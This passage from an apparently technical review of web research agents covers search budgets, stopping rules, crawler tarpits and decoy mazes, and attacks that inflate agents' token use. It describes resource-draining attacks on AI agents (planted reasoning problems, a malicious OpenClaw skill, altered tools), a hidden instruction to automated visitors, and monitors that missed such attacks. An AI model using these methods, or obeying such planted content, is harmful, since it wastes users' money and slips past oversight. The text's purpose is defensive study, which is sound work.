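A simpler approach is to tell the agent how much of its budget remains and let it decide. In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, plain agents left most of a large budget unused. The researchers added a tracker that shows, after every tool call, how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. With a limit of 100 calls to each tool, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6%, and two other models had similar gains.

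The tracker also made small budgets more useful. With a limit of ten calls per tool, the agent with the tracker got 12.8% of questions right at an average cost of 6.8 cents per question. The plain agent needed a limit of 100 to do about as well, at 9.9 cents. With a limit of ten, the plain agent got 10.3% right at 5.2 cents, so the tracker improved accuracy partly by getting the agent to do more.

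Liu, Wang and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS, which checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. It accepts an answer that meets them all. If some conditions remain unchecked but the line of search looks promising and the budget allows, it continues. If it finds a contradiction, or has too little budget left to pursue that line, it switches to another. Whenever it continues or switches, it replaces the old transcript with a short summary that includes what went wrong. This should reduce the problem that Liang and colleagues saw in resumed searches.

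BATS got 24.6% right with Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same limit of 100. Part of this gain came from further attempts after it had accepted an answer. It got 18.7% when it stopped at the first accepted answer, and only 15.4% without the checking step. These results come from 2025 models, and GLM 5.1 has since reached 64% on a sample of BrowseComp questions, so the comparisons between versions are more informative than the scores.

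An agent that knows its budget may still keep using a bad source. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a search tool that failed in controlled ways. They found that smaller models told they had eight actions mostly waited until the eighth to answer. When the limit doubled to 16, they waited until the sixteenth, making roughly twice as many calls to a failing source but answering no more questions correctly.

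### Enforcing a rule from outside the model

Zhang and colleagues also tried putting a leaving rule in the instructions, telling models to answer after five useless results in a row. Most of the models they tested this way followed the rule poorly or not at all. The smaller models still didn't stop at five when shown a running count of useless results. The researchers then had the harness enforce the rule. Once a model had judged five results in a row useless, the harness allowed it only to answer.

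The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over six conditions. The source worked throughout in one condition, always failed in another, recovered after one to three failures in three others, and broke down partway in the last.

| Model | No help | Budget stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 32.8 | 20.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 32.8 |
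| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 43.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 58.1 | 52.6 | 57.2 |

Stating the budget was about as accurate as enforcing the rule, and much more accurate for Qwen2.5-7B, which tended to answer too early. Unlike stating the budget, enforcing the rule kept the stopping point the same when the budget doubled. For every model, using both was better than or nearly as good as using either alone. The rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 50.1% to 59.8%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 decided when to stop partly from the evidence without help, and its overall gain of about two points could be due to chance.

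In these tests, stopping meant answering from memory, but a web agent can usually go to another source. Zhang and colleagues tested this option by adding a slower backup search tool that always worked. The two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on 17% of questions by its fourth action, and it answered 5% of questions correctly, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. No model became more likely to switch as useless results accumulated. Disabling the main tool after five useless results produced this increase in both models for which the researchers report it.

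The enforced rule required three to five extra model calls per question to judge the results. A program that extracted the judgements from the model's reasoning avoided these calls with almost no loss of accuracy, except with Qwen2.5-7B, whose reasoning rarely included any. The rule's threshold of five is harder to apply to the web, because Zhang and colleagues chose it for sources that recovered after at most three failures. When they made sources recover later, the rule could end a search just before the source began to work.

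### Training an agent to know when to leave

Training could in principle teach the model when to leave, but rewarding it for what it collects may not be enough. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained simulated foragers in a small two-dimensional world with two patches. The reward for each step in a patch started at about 30 and fell by roughly 1% per step. By the marginal value theorem, the best stay was about 24 steps when the patches were three squares apart and about 40 when they were nine apart.

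One forager, DreamerV2, learned to predict how its surroundings would change and used those predictions to plan. It came close to the best length of stay at each of four distances, but tended to stay too long at three or more of them. PPO, which learned from rewards without such a model, overstayed far more, especially when the best stay was shortest. A third forager failed to learn the task. The result supports judging a patch by what it is likely to yield next, as PatchScout's predicted-yield rules do. But it is weak evidence about why DreamerV2 did better, because the algorithms also differ in other ways and Fonseca and colleagues did not tune any of them.

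A trainer can also give the agent feedback during the search instead of only at the end. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) scores each search step by how new its information is and how much it helps with the question. If the score stays below a threshold for several steps in a row, the trainer inserts an instruction to stop searching. For example, with a threshold of 0.2 and a limit of three low steps, an agent whose steps scored 0.7, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05 would have to stop after the fourth. A useful step restarts the count, just as a find restarts the clock in the foraging rule of leaving after a set time without one.

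The trainer also corrected agents that stopped too soon. If recent steps had been useful but the model's confidence in the right answer was still low, the trainer instructed the agent to search once more. It gave fewer of these instructions as training went on, and the finished agent, DeepControl, worked without any.

DeepControl, using a model with seven billion parameters, answered an average of 47.9% of questions exactly right across seven question sets. That is about five points higher than the stronger of the two versions of Search-R1 in the comparison, which scored 43.1%. The 9.4-point gain that Xiong and colleagues report is over the weaker version. In tests with a smaller model, removing the instructions to stop or continue lowered the average from 41.1% to 38.0%. Removing the control over how much of each document the agent read lowered it further, to 36.4%. The agents searched a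 fixed copy of Wikipedia, not the live web. The instruction to continue depended on the trainer knowing the right answer, so a designer couldn't simply run the same controls during a real search.

An agent can learn the wrong rule even from good examples of when to stop. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions. After training on ordinary examples, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. It had learned to rely on length because longer conversations more often contain enough information.

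They addressed this by training the model on pairs of almost identical conversations. They looked for a question and answer that sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled the conversation ending there "terminate". They then replaced that last exchange with one that left the chance below 30%, and labelled the result "continue". Both conversations were the same length, so the model could tell them apart only by their content. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation of each decision for the model to learn from.

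The untrained model made the right decision on 56.7% of the test conversations in these pairs. Training on pairs alone raised this to 84.9%, but training on pairs with the explanations raised it only to 66.3%. Liu, Qu and colleagues still prefer the version with explanations because its decisions were steadier over a conversation and its internal representations seemed to generalise better, although they tested the second point on only about 30 conversations. On skin conditions, which the training had not covered, their method still beat stopping after a fixed number of questions, though by less than before, while ordinary training did worse than the fixed number.

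They tested the method on diagnosis and mathematics, not on web search. To use it for a web agent, a trainer could take a search that ends with the page that answers the question and replace that page with one on the same subject that lacks the answer. Finding these pages takes a lot of computation, because the trainer has to measure the chance of success at many points in each search. The training set would also need replacement pages that confidently give a wrong answer. Otherwise the agent might learn to stop at any page that seems to answer the question.

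## Recognising tarpits and mazes of decoy pages

Under a rule based on yield, an agent leaves a site when its pages stop being useful. But some sites never run out of pages, and on a few of them the pages keep looking useful, so the rule may never apply. Most deliberate traps of this kind target crawlers, but they can also catch an agent, so it needs to recognise them and limit what it can lose there.

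### Endless sites

A calendar is the classic accidental trap. Each page links to the next month, and the server creates a page for any month a visitor requests, so a program that follows every link will eventually reach empty months in the year 9000. Programmers call such a site a spider trap, after an old name for crawlers. *IRLbot* (Lee, Leonard and colleagues, 2009) describes many of them, encountered while building a crawler that downloaded more than six billion pages. They included calendars, tests of server software, spammers' sites, deliberate traps, and sites with no apparent purpose. Such a site would start to dominate the crawler's queue within three or four levels of links.

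A site can also be finite and genuine but far too large to read. Git.kernel.org holds the source code of Linux, which has a history of about 1.48 million recorded changes. It also holds about 922 copies of the project, each with its own web page for every change. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Creepy crawlies*, counts several billion valid addresses, most of them leading to duplicates. An agent looking into one change could read hundreds of copies of its page, all accurate, and learn nothing after the first.

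### Nepenthes, Iocaine and AI Labyrinth

Nepenthes is a program that deliberately generates an endless website. A pseudonymous developer released it in January 2025. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, every page has random links to more pages of the same kind, and the server sends each page very slowly to waste the crawler's time. The text comes from a Markov chain, a program that picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in some sample text. The result resembles English for a few words at a time but makes no sense. One page described something about the Red Sox and the Dutch that "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas".

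Iocaine, from the same month, instead relies on the site's server to pick out visitors that look like AI crawlers and send them generated pages, while everyone else gets the real site. An agent can therefore receive generated pages at the correct address of a real organisation, without following any odd links. Iocaine leaves any slowing down to the server, according to its documentation, *iocaine*.

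AI Labyrinth is a service from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for nearly 20% of websites, according to *Scraping the Web?*. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that when the company detects a bot that seems to be ignoring a site's rules, it inserts links that people cannot see into the site's pages. The links lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance about scientific subjects. Cloudflare kept these pages factual to avoid spreading misinformation, but they are unrelated to the site. It also marks them so that search engines won't list them.

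Cloudflare chose a maze because blocking a bot alerts its operator, who can then try something else. The maze also identifies bots, since a person would never follow the hidden links. Cloudflare records the details of bots that do, and its customers can use those records to block them. An agent that enters the maze may therefore lose access to other sites as well as part of its budget.

### What the traps have caught

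Cloudflare still offers the service, and its documentation page *AI Labyrinth*, updated in August 2026, explains how to switch it on. Neither that page nor the original announcement gives a figure for how much crawling the maze has absorbed.

The evidence on the other two is better. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sent a simple crawler into their own copy of Iocaine and into an ordinary site with the same page size and number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request removed one address from the crawler's queue and added 4.37 new ones on average. When the researchers stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests, it had 5,053 addresses waiting.

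Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also looked for the traps' output in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training datasets use. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 495 different pages from the maze that Nepenthes's developer runs. That is a small number for six months, which suggests that Common Crawl's own limits kept its crawler from getting stuck. One page from an earlier crawl had reached FineWeb, a published training dataset.

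Other crawlers seem to have much looser limits. For *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) set up a fictitious company's website with tens of billions of possible pages and did nothing to slow or block visitors. The site served a billion requests in five months. Alibaba's Qwen crawler made about 248 million of them, and GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, made 151 million.

Silvers also lists 9,274 requests under the name "OpenAI ChatGPT", which are probably pages that ChatGPT fetched to answer users. GPTBot made about 16,000 times as many. The ChatGPT figure is weak evidence about agents because it doesn't show how many pages each visit took, but it doesn't suggest that many agents were getting lost. Agents have fewer chances to get lost than crawlers because they usually start from search results and stop when they have an answer, and search engines shouldn't list AI Labyrinth's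 pages. The risk is greater for an agent that collects thousands of pages by following links, as PatchScout does, because it behaves much like a crawler. Agents will also enter a maze if their tools lead them to it, as happened with Zhan and colleagues' circular citations.

### Why owners set traps, and what a refusal means

Most owners who set traps are trying to protect their servers. Ryabitsev reports that kernel.org uses 14 processor cores solely to turn code changes into web pages for scrapers, which takes more computing than all legitimate use of the site. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day from a database of charitable donors and had never sent the site a visitor. The Community Science Institute wants the public to use its data but has to block AI crawlers because their traffic slows the site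 down for people. According to *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025), which describes that case, even well-behaved crawlers can disrupt a small organisation's server.

Site owners can use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but the file has no legal force, and *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that scrapers only partly obey it. Owners can also set traps such as Iocaine. In Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, Iocaine's developer said it eliminated about 94% of the bot traffic to his site. Some owners also want to do damage. The developer of Nepenthes told 404 Media that releasing it was partly an expression of rage at where the internet and the world were heading, and that change would require "causing real pain to those above".

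So before it looks for signs of a trap, the agent should follow the owner's wishes by reading robots.txt and staying out of the parts of the site that the file disallows. OpenAI no longer promises to do this for pages that a user has requested, but serving a page puts the same load on the owner's server whoever requested it.

The agent should also leave if the server returns code 403, which means that it refuses to provide the page, or 429, which means that the visitor has sent too many requests. A server that returns 429 may accept requests again later, but the agent should treat both codes as refusals for the current task. It should not retry or change its name or address to look like a different visitor. It should record that the site refused it, not that the site had nothing useful, and go elsewhere. If the page is essential, the agent can give the user the URL.

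Accepting a refusal is also in the agent's interest, because retrying uses up calls and an agent that pushes past a refusal is behaving like the bots that Cloudflare sends into its maze. The signs of a trap described below are meant to help an agent decide when to leave, and it should never use them to find a way round an owner's defences.

Obeying a site's instructions to crawlers keeps an agent out of only some traps. Cloudflare adds a "nofollow" tag to its hidden links, and a bot that respects the tag will never enter the maze. But the developer of Nepenthes leaves the demonstration maze open to crawlers in robots.txt. Silvers's site also had a valid robots.txt. Anthropic's crawler requested it about 245,000 times and still made 63 million requests to the site.

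### Why a yield rule can miss a maze

A maze that generates pages about the user's question can keep an agent from leaving, as the University of Chicago's website did with PatchScout. If the agent judges each page on its own and finds half of them relevant, the yield is still 0.5 after 1,000 pages, so the agent will never leave under a rule that requires the yield to fall below an average of 0.2.

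The maze can do further harm if the agent leaves for some other reason. With PatchScout's moving average, a patch that yields 0.5 raises a baseline of 0.2 to 0.29. The agent will then leave ordinary sites too early, because their yield of 0.2 is below the raised baseline.

A language model that reads a page of Markov text should see that it is nonsense, and Iocaine's pages contain titles and links but no articles. Neither yields anything, so an ordinary rule for leaving unproductive sources works well. AI Labyrinth's pages are true and well written, so an agent that counts any informative page as a gain may stay. An agent that asks whether the pages help with its question will leave.

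False text that reads fluently is harder to detect. Poison Fountain is a service that generates text and code with deliberate mistakes, and website owners can set up their servers to pass crawlers' requests to it. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had people check 158 of its texts, they found defects in 110, mostly broken logic or invented facts. Two automated measures that looked only at the text missed such defects. A standard measure of how predictable text is rated the service's output above ordinary web pages. A program trained to recognise educational pages gave it a slightly higher average score than a curated set of web pages.

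The remedy is for the agent to count only verified gain as a reason to stay on a site. Suppose it has read ten pages and marked six as relevant. It then looks for support for the most important claim on a site with a different owner. If it finds none, its verified gain is still zero, and the six relevant pages are no reason to stay. If reading a page takes one call and each check takes two, checking once every ten pages adds 20% to the number of calls.

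A site may be legitimate even if the agent can't confirm its claims elsewhere. For example, a university may be the only source for the details of its own support programme. The agent can then confirm that the site belongs to the university, perhaps through a link from an accreditation body, and attribute the details to the university when it gives them to the user.

### Decoys that adapt to the agent

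The traps described so far do not respond to what a visitor is looking for, but some newer ones target language models specifically. In September 2026, *Let's Build Together* (Trent, 2026) announced Drosera, an early-stage tool that hides a polite request to automated visitors in a page. An ordinary crawler can't understand the request, so any visitor that carries it out is probably a language model. An agent that takes instructions only from its user would ignore the request and so would not reveal itself.

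In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a decoy that changes as an agent explores it, to protect websites from agents that look for security holes. A small language model added material that matched what the agent seemed to be after, and a second program kept the new material consistent with everything the agent had already seen. They tested the decoy on agents running four models. Each agent had up to 200 tool calls and attacked each of 15 web applications three times.

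The decoy received 49.9% of all the agents' calls. After entering it, agents directed 57.2% of their remaining actions at it. The agents reported success 724 times, and 648 of those reports (89.5%) relied on evidence from the decoy. None of the agents broke into a real application, although without any defence they had succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application.

Fixed decoys did not prevent any break-ins, and the agents still succeeded in 29 combinations. Of the 13 fixed decoys, the agents ignored six and gave up on five after one or two checks. A quick check was enough to recognise a decoy that led no further, but the adaptive decoy always gave the agents a plausible next step.

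Wang and colleagues also tested an agent designed to look out for decoys. The adaptive decoy still took up 39.6% of its calls, about the same as the 37.7% for an unsuspecting agent running the same model. But 77.6% of its success reports relied on the decoy, compared with 96.5% for the unsuspecting agent.

The experiment shows why an agent shouldn't trust a site just because its pages agree with one another. The attacking agents kept checking what they found, but many of the answers came from the decoy itself. Research agents aren't attackers, so most site owners have little reason to build a decoy this elaborate for them.

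### Signs of a trap and their false positives

No single sign separates a trap from an honest site. Each of the five in this table also appears on some honest sites, and some traps lack it:

| Sign | Honest sites that show it | Traps that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is many links deep with no verified gain | Archives, legal codes, long lists split over many pages | Iocaine, which can replace the first page the agent opens |
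| Pages share a template and differ only in details | Shops, directories, copies of other sites | Poison Fountain, which writes a new text for each request |
| No independent site links to it | New or obscure sites | Mazes inside well-known sites |
| Replies are slow | Sites on cheap or overloaded servers | AI Labyrinth, Silvers's site |
| Pages drift away from the question | Sites that the agent reached through a poor query | Decoys that adapt to the agent |

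Cloudflare's rule of thumb is that no person would go four links into a maze of generated nonsense. This works for Cloudflare because only suspected bots see the first link, but it would be a poor rule for an agent on an ordinary site, where the page it needs may be six links away. The agent should pay attention to depth only if it has found no verified information on the way down.

Checking for exact copies is easy but catches only the crudest traps. One blogger's home-made tarpit reused a small stock of pages, and Common Crawl stored 179 captures of it that contained only 55 different documents. One page appeared at 13 addresses. Nearly every page of the Nepenthes maze had its own text, so removing duplicates would hardly have reduced it. Copies are also common on legitimate sites. Lee and colleagues cite estimates that a crawler could skip 20–40% of the pages it downloads because they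 are duplicates. They also warn that comparing pages can give the wrong result, because two sites may have identical front pages whose links lead to different content.

Slow replies are probably the weakest sign of a trap. Nepenthes is slow by design, but Silvers's site responded in about ten milliseconds, and Cloudflare stores its decoy pages in advance so that they load quickly. A legitimate site may also be slow because crawlers are overloading it, so an agent that took slowness as proof of a trap would avoid the sites that crawlers have harmed most.

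Some traps also return a page for any address, and Poison Fountain does this even for robots.txt. An agent that already has doubts could request one made-up address, since an honest site should reply that the page does not exist. AI Labyrinth would probably pass this test because its pages are fixed, and some honest sites would fail it because they show their home page instead of an error.

Two or three weak signs together can be enough to act on. Suppose 5% of sites are endless, and each sign is five times as likely on an endless site as on an honest one. If the signs are independent, one raises the probability that a site is endless from 5% to 21%, two raise it to 57%, and three raise it to 87%. Real signs overlap, since a large archive is both deep and repetitive, so the true figures for two or three signs would be lower. Two signs and no verified gain are still a good enough reason to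 leave, because the agent can come back later if it leaves an honest site by mistake.

### Page limits per domain

A trap may show none of these signs, so an agent also needs a limit on how many pages it reads from one site. Lee and colleagues rejected a single limit for all sites, because some legitimate sites had over a hundred million pages and their crawler was meant to cover the whole web. The objection matters less for an agent that can read only 2,000 pages in total, but a limit low enough to protect against a trap can also cut off the best source.

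They solved this by giving each domain a page allowance based on how many other domains linked to it. In each round, the crawler could fetch ten pages from most domains, and between 10 and 10,000 from each of the 10,000 domains that the most other domains linked to. It moved addresses beyond the allowance to later queues instead of discarding them, so a site with an allowance of ten and 1,000 waiting addresses would need 100 rounds. An endless site could therefore keep producing links without crowding out other sites.

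Lee and colleagues counted linking domains instead of linking pages because spammers have to pay for domains. Over the whole crawl, they downloaded an average of 1.2 pages from each domain with one incoming link, 68 from each with two, and about 43,000 from each with half a million or more. They inspected the 1,000 most-linked domains by hand and found that most were legitimate. They did not compare the crawl with one run without the allowances, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

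This method is weaker against recent traps. Iocaine and AI Labyrinth run inside real websites, some of which have many incoming links, and the rule would give the largest allowances to mazes on the sites with the most of them. An agent also rarely knows how many domains link to a site.

The agent could instead raise a site's page limit each time it verifies a find there. For example, it might start with a limit of ten pages and add ten for each verified find. It would never reach the limit on a site with a find every eight pages, because the limit would be 20 after the first find and 30 after the second. It would leave a maze after ten pages. The starting limit has to be higher than the number of pages the agent usually reads before a find, or it will leave genuine sites just before they become useful. Like Lee and colleagues' crawler, the agent can save the remaining links and return to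 them if it has pages left at the end.

The limit should cover a registered domain and all its subdomains, because an owner can create subdomains for free. Silvers lists 25 busy subdomains on the fictitious company's site, 16 of which received more than nine million requests each. He suspects that many crawlers treat each subdomain as a separate website. An agent that allowed 50 pages per subdomain could read 1,250 pages across those 25. Blogging platforms are an exception, because thousands of unrelated authors may share one domain. On these platforms, the agent can set a limit for each author and a higher one for the whole platform.

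Suppose an agent has 2,000 pages to spend on 40 sites, two of which are endless, and each honest site would take 50 pages. If it visits them in random order, the two endless sites cost it:

| Limit per site | Pages lost | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 to 2,000, with an average of about 1,370 | 5–100%, with an average of 68% |
| 50 pages | 100 | 5% |
| 10 pages, plus 10 per verified find | 20 | 1% |

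Without a limit on pages per site, the agent uses up the rest of its page budget on the first endless site it opens. If it opens an endless site before any other, it reads none of the 38 honest sites. On average it reads about 13. With a limit of 50 pages per site, it can read all 38.

The 50-page limit would be too low if one of the honest sites were a directory with 200 useful pages. PatchScout's results suggest that this loss is usually acceptable, since leaving every patch after 50 pages did nearly as well as the best yield rules on some topics. The limit also caps only the pages wasted on each trap, not the number of traps the agent enters. If 20 of the 40 sites were endless, the agent would waste half its budget on them even with the same limit. An agent that reaches its limit on several sites in a row without any verified gain should stop opening results from that search and try a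 different query or search tool.

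## Limiting what a source can make an agent spend

A limit on the number of pages protects an agent only if pages take a similar number of tokens to process, and some take far more than others. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) added 512 KiB of repetitive text to a single tool reply, which raised their agent's average use from about 179,000 to 913,000 tokens per task. The extra tokens would have been enough to read about 100 Wikipedia articles of the length used in *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025).

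A source can make an agent more expensive to run by prolonging the model's reasoning, by filling the context with text that the model re-reads at every later step, or by leading the agent to make a long series of tool calls. Most of the evidence comes from attacks that researchers built, but a legitimate page with an enormous table also fills the context.

### Longer hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer. Providers bill this work as output and often hide it from the user. Kumar and colleagues inserted an unrelated problem that takes many steps to solve into text that models had retrieved to answer a question. They tested nine models on 100 FreshQA questions with long Wikipedia articles and 100 SQuAD questions with short passages. For most models, the insertion added only about 330 tokens to the text.

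OpenAI's o1 normally used 570 reasoning tokens on a FreshQA question. With the insertion it used 7,150, or 13 times as many, and its accuracy rose from 91% to 95%. On SQuAD its reasoning grew 46-fold, and it still answered every question correctly. Across the nine models, reasoning grew 3- to 13-fold on FreshQA and 13- to 46-fold on SQuAD. Accuracy on FreshQA never changed by more than five points.

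The bill grows less than the amount of reasoning because it also covers the tokens in the article the model reads. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the bill for using o1 rises about fourfold on a FreshQA question and about 34-fold on a short SQuAD passage.

Newer models are not more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, so those tokens cost about 20 cents, as much as 20 searches with Anthropic's search tool.

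Three filters for catching planted instructions missed the insertion. Paraphrasing the retrieved text before the model read it brought reasoning back to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal level, but accuracy on a harder set of questions fell from 60% to 40–50%. Kumar and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, setting the reasoning limit from the user's question alone, since a page cannot change the question. A developer can also cap the output of each call, but if the cap is too low, the user may pay for an unfinished answer.

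### A context that grows with every reply

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how useless text in tool replies lengthens later model calls during a three-page document search. When they added 400 useless tokens to the first reply only, each of the next three model calls was about 400 tokens longer. When they added 400 to every reply, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 to 1,214. Removing the useless text before the next call eliminated the excess, and the agent still completed the search.

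In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar effect in OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent that users extend with "skills", installable packages of instructions and code. Their malicious skill supplied the correct information, but only after the agent had gone through several rounds of unnecessary verification. They ran it on three commercial models at three strengths.

At full strength, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 218,697 input tokens, compared with 13,337 for an ordinary request. It wrote only 1,273 tokens, so almost all the extra use came from re-reading. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a script to produce the text that the skill demanded, which kept its input at about 2.8 times the ordinary level regardless of how much text was demanded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about five times its ordinary input, cost about a dollar, and did not return the expected result. The other eight combinations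 of model and strength returned the right result.

Dong and colleagues compared the skill with similar ordinary requests, not the same task, so part of each difference may come from the task. They also calculated costs without the discount that providers give for text they have recently processed and stored. About 91% of Gemini's input was such text, so its actual bill would have been lower. But the discount doesn't remove the problem, because input tokens still account for most of the cost of coding agents even with the discount, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026).

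### Chains of tool calls

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tools so that an agent had to make several extra calls, each containing a long text it had to write, before it received the usual result. They tested six models in a simulated agent on 464 queries that each needed one tool. The models normally wrote 87 to 1,298 tokens per query, depending on the model and the question set. With the altered tools, they wrote about 57,000 to 90,000, which was 66 to 658 times as many.

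The attack succeeded and the models still completed the task on 76–96% of queries. With the original tools, they completed it on 84–100%. The simulation's limit of 16,384 tokens per output did not prevent the drain, because the attack spread its token use over several calls.

Zhou and colleagues measured the 658-fold increase in output tokens, starting from a query that normally needed only 87. Dong and colleagues measured Clawdrain's increase in input tokens, in a complete agent that read thousands of tokens of instructions even for an ordinary request. The figures therefore don't mean that the first attack is 40 times as strong as Clawdrain.

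### Why a correct answer reveals nothing

In all three studies, the agents usually finished the task correctly despite the drain, so neither checking the answer nor running a benchmark that reports only accuracy can detect it.

Checking the transcript for suspicious behaviour may not work either. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to monitor themselves and had two safety models judge the full transcripts. These checks flagged their attack less than 3% of the time, probably because the extra calls it caused looked like a necessary part of using the tool.

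A user may see no sign that a source is making the agent do extra work. Dong and colleagues note that a chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may show only brief progress messages and a scheduled task may show nothing while it runs. Someone who pays a flat subscription doesn't see the extra cost, because the service provider pays it.

The agent's program can detect excessive token use by measuring it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a rule that stops an agent when its input grows between two calls by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first input. The rule wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 honest runs. When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against a set of four limits, this rule triggered first in 40. But they could also construct attacks in which the input grew slowly enough to avoid the rule, so an agent also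 needs limits on total use.

### A token account for ten steps

Suppose a task takes ten model calls. The instructions take up 3,000 tokens, and each of the first nine calls brings back a reply of 2,000 tokens, which stays in the context. If N is the number of calls, P the size of the instructions and T the size of a reply, the total input is:

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2 = 30,000 + 90,000 = 120,000 tokens

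Now suppose the first reply contains 20,000 extra tokens. The model reads them in each of the nine remaining calls, which adds 180,000 tokens and brings the total to 300,000. If they were in the ninth reply instead, they would add only 20,000. An oversized reply therefore adds more tokens to the total the earlier it arrives.

A source can also spread the same 20,000 tokens over several replies. If each of the first eight replies contains 2,500 extra tokens, the total is 230,000. The table shows what three limits would do in each case:

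| Limit | All in the first reply | Spread over eight replies | Does the agent finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 230,000 | Yes |
| 5,000 tokens per reply | 147,000 (saves 153,000) | 230,000 (saves nothing) | Yes |
| 40,000 tokens per source, counting re-reading | 140,000 (saves 160,000) | 135,000 (saves 95,000) | Yes |
| 200,000 tokens per task | 183,000 (saves 117,000) | 189,000 (saves 41,000) | No, it stops after seven or nine calls |

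The limit per reply cuts off each reply after 5,000 tokens, so the agent finishes only if the useful part comes before that point. When a source would exceed its limit, the program replaces each of that source's replies with a 2,000-token extract, and the agent continues elsewhere.

The per-source limit works in both cases, but it can also affect an honest source. If all nine ordinary replies came from one site, the seventh call would take that site past 40,000 tokens. The per-task limit is the least efficient because it lets most of the waste happen and the agent still doesn't finish the task. It is necessary, though, because a task may involve many sources that each stay just under the per-source limit.

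Replacing old replies with short factual summaries is much safer than deleting them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared the two on 12 tasks that needed information from earlier steps, using models from two providers. Agents with summaries completed 10 and 11 of the tasks, while those whose old replies had been deleted completed two. On a separate set of tasks with padded replies, keeping the full text cost 21–36% more than either alternative.

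These limits apply only to input, so they would not stop the attack in *OverThink*. The agent should also count reasoning and other output towards the same totals, preferably at their higher price.

### How Bounded Autonomy sets a budget

Chen and colleagues built a defence that limits what an agent may spend on each part of a task before the agent starts that part. They tested it on 127 tasks, a few of them practice tasks and the rest customer-service tasks for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. The comparison agent divided tasks into subtasks in the same way but had no spending controls.

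Each subtask receives one allowance, which the agent cannot renew by retrying or changing its plan:

allowance = 1.02 × the larger of (reference need, maximum cost of the first call)

The researchers calculated the reference need from honest training runs. They found the subtask that used the most tokens in each task and chose a value that covered 95% of these subtasks. They then adjusted it according to how far similar estimates had missed on tasks left out of the calculation. The first call can use at most its input plus the longest output the model may write. If the reference need is 60,000 tokens and the first call has 10,000 tokens of input and up to 16,000 of output, the subtask gets 61,200 tokens.

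Before each call, a program outside the model reserves the most that the call could use from the agent's budget. If the remaining budget can't cover that amount, the call doesn't run. If the call does run, the program then returns whatever it didn't use. This prevents a single large call from exceeding the budget.

The program also checks the company's records to confirm that a subtask is complete, instead of relying on the agent's report. The agent then starts the next subtask with a short summary, not the full transcript. A tenth of the total budget is held back for recovery, which allows up to three further attempts on interrupted subtasks across the whole task.

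Chen and colleagues tested three attacks, each at four strengths. The first added 128 KiB of useless text after as many as four tool calls. The second added up to 512 KiB to one reply, and the third returned up to four false timeout errors. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the greatest strength:

| Condition | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with it | Tokens saved | Change in task success |
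|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None | None (76% for both) |
| Text added after four calls | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% to 43% |
| One oversized reply | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | Down 3 points |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% to 48% |

The defence worked best against the oversized reply and did almost no harm when there was no attack. Against repeated additions, it saved about a fifth of the tokens but lowered task success by 14 percentage points, which many users would consider too large a loss for that saving. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it again saved the most against the oversized reply (about 74%), but when each of the three attacks was at its strongest, task success was lower with the defence than without it.

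Averaged over all strengths, the Qwen agent completed 55–64% of tasks with the recovery budget and only 21–31% without it. Stopping an agent that has exceeded its allowance limits its spending, but most of the tasks fail unless the agent can resume from a clean context.

Chen and colleagues did not compare their system with a simple cap on reply length, which might have achieved much of the saving against the oversized reply. Their method also needs reliable records of progress, such as an airline database that shows whether the agent changed a booking. No database shows whether an agent has found every college with an autism programme. For a web agent, the closest substitute is to release more of the budget only after a verified gain.

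### Limits that interrupt honest work

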